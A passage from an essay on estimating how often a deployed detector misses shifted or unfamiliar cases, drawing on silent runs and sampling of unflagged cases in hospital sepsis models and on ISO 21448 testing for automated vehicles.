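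A language model trained on text up to 1913 should assign low probability to a description of a patient on a ventilator, whether the patient is awake or has no reflexes, so low probability alone can't be used to detect splintering. A better test would describe both patients in words a reader in 1913 would understand, ask the model many times whether each is alive, and compare how much the answers vary. More variation for the patient without reflexes would indicate uncertainty about death as well as about the ventilator.

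The models may still be too weak for this. On a multiple-choice science test where guessing gets about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, compared with 51.6% for a smaller modern model. Inconsistent answers about the ventilator patient could therefore reflect poor reasoning rather than a real ambiguity in the concept.

### Running a detector silently

Testing during deployment avoids hindsight because nobody yet knows which shifts will occur. In a silent run, the detector scores real cases as they arrive, but the staff don't see its flags. The tester stores each score with a timestamp and later compares it with what happened.

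The stored times rule out the kind of leakage that inflated the sepsis figures. They also show whether a flag came early enough to be useful. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined a year of visits to two emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes. Doctors could see the alerts in that study, which makes the results harder to interpret, because an alert can change the treatment and therefore the outcome, an effect that running a detector silently removes.

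But the detector protects nobody during a silent run, so a hospital needs to decide beforehand when someone will tell staff about a flag, for example if the detector flags a decision to stop treatment. A silent run also can't show whether people would respond to the flags. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis model's alerts in 2023.

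Once the detector is in use, the operator can record incidents, including near misses and complaints, because these may involve shifts that nobody had listed. For each incident, the operator should save the input, the detector's score and the definition in force at the time. For example, the second version of the sepsis model learned from a newer definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so the count of its misses depends on which definition the hospital uses.

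An incident record can't provide a miss rate, though, because it contains only the failures somebody noticed. If a customer never tests the metal in a rube, the sorter's mistakes on vanadium produce no complaints.

### Reviewing unflagged cases

To estimate how much a detector misses, someone has to examine cases it didn't flag. The study of the two emergency departments did this by applying a standard definition of sepsis to all the records.

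| | Visits | With sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 7,183 | 2,253 | 31% |
| No alert | 138,702 | 3,180 | 2.3% |

A hospital that followed up only the alerts would learn that 31% of them were right, but not that 59% of the patients with sepsis never triggered one. Only 2.3% of the visits without an alert involved sepsis, but there were so many of these visits that they contained most of the sepsis cases. A random sample of 3,000 visits without an alert would have included about 69 with sepsis.

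*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital stays and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, with large differences between institutions. It advises hospitals to run their own checks.

No standard definition of splintering can identify the misses, so people have to review unflagged cases individually. If they review 3,000 random unflagged cases and find no misses, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about one in a thousand unflagged cases is a miss, by the same calculation as for a detector that catches every tested shift. Among ten million unflagged decisions, that could still mean about 10,000 misses.

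| Unflagged cases reviewed, no misses found | Highest plausible miss rate | Misses still possible in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

These limits assume that the reviewers recognise every miss. If they recognise only half, the limit for 3,000 cases doubles to 0.2%, or 20,000 misses. If they don't know that metal matters, they could approve any number of vanadium rubes and the calculation would be worthless. Reviewers should therefore have information that the detector lacks, such as an occasional assay of the metal or a conversation with the patient's family.

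The limits also apply only to the period of the sample. A clean review in January doesn't show how the detector will handle a supplier who arrives in February. If reviewers check 250 cases a month, they will have checked 3,000 after a year, but the limit for any single month is still about 1.2%. A detector could miss 1% of cases in one month and none in the others, which would barely change the yearly figure.

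A random sample will usually miss very rare cases. If ten million decisions include 100 patients of a new kind, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including any of them. Reviewers can improve their chances of finding such cases by also checking those that scored just below the threshold, came from a new source or set off a different detector. They should keep these extra cases separate from the random sample, because cases chosen for being suspicious can't be used directly to calculate an overall miss rate.

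### Unknown scenarios on the road

The car industry has turned some of these ideas into a standard, ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. Its forerunner, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), gives an example that looks much like splintering. A detection system recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, but then rejects the detection because a pedestrian couldn't move that fast.

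The 2019 document divides driving scenarios into four areas: known safe, known unsafe, unknown unsafe and unknown safe. Developers can test the known unsafe scenarios directly and address them by improving the vehicle or restricting its use. They can't list the unknown unsafe ones, so they aim to make this area as small as possible with an acceptable level of effort. Any unknown unsafe scenario that testing uncovers moves to the known unsafe area.

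The document suggests gathering evidence with methods such as long drives, whole-fleet tests, randomised inputs, unusual cases and tests based on road experience. Developers must justify how long they test and argue that the test conditions represent real use. The current version, ISO (2022), has a separate clause on unknown scenarios and adds another on monitoring vehicles after release.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain how an example in the standard calculates the distance to drive. If A is the highest acceptable rate of a dangerous event and α is the accepted risk of passing an unsafe vehicle, the test vehicles have to cover a distance of

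−ln(α) / A

without a single such event. With α at 5% and a limit of one unnecessary emergency braking per million kilometres, this is about three million kilometres. It is the same calculation as for the 3,000 reviewed cases, with kilometres in place of cases. If the car brakes unnecessarily along the way, it fails, and the developers can't simply extend the drive until the average looks acceptable.

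The formula assumes that events are independent, that their rate stays constant and that the routes cover the relevant scenarios, both known and unknown. The last assumption is the hardest to justify, for the same reason that testers can't sample at random from all possible shifts. Driving on public roads produces scenarios that no engineer chose, but only those that occur on the roads and in the years tested. For highly automated cars, the required distances are impractically long. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the driving required and found that each had important gaps and none could fully replace road testing.

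In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) criticise the standard for having few binding requirements. None of the clauses they examined on hazards, their causes and the testing strategy requires manufacturers to quantify the risk. They also note that the standard treats a vehicle's intended function as the one its developers specified, although what society wants, what the engineers meant and what they wrote down can all differ.

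Carmakers can also recognise failures more easily. The standard counts only physical injury and damage to people's health as harm, and a test driver knows when the car has braked for no reason. A reviewer of hospital records in 1953, however, might have seen that a ventilated patient without reflexes had a beating heart, and concluded that the detector was right not to flag the case.
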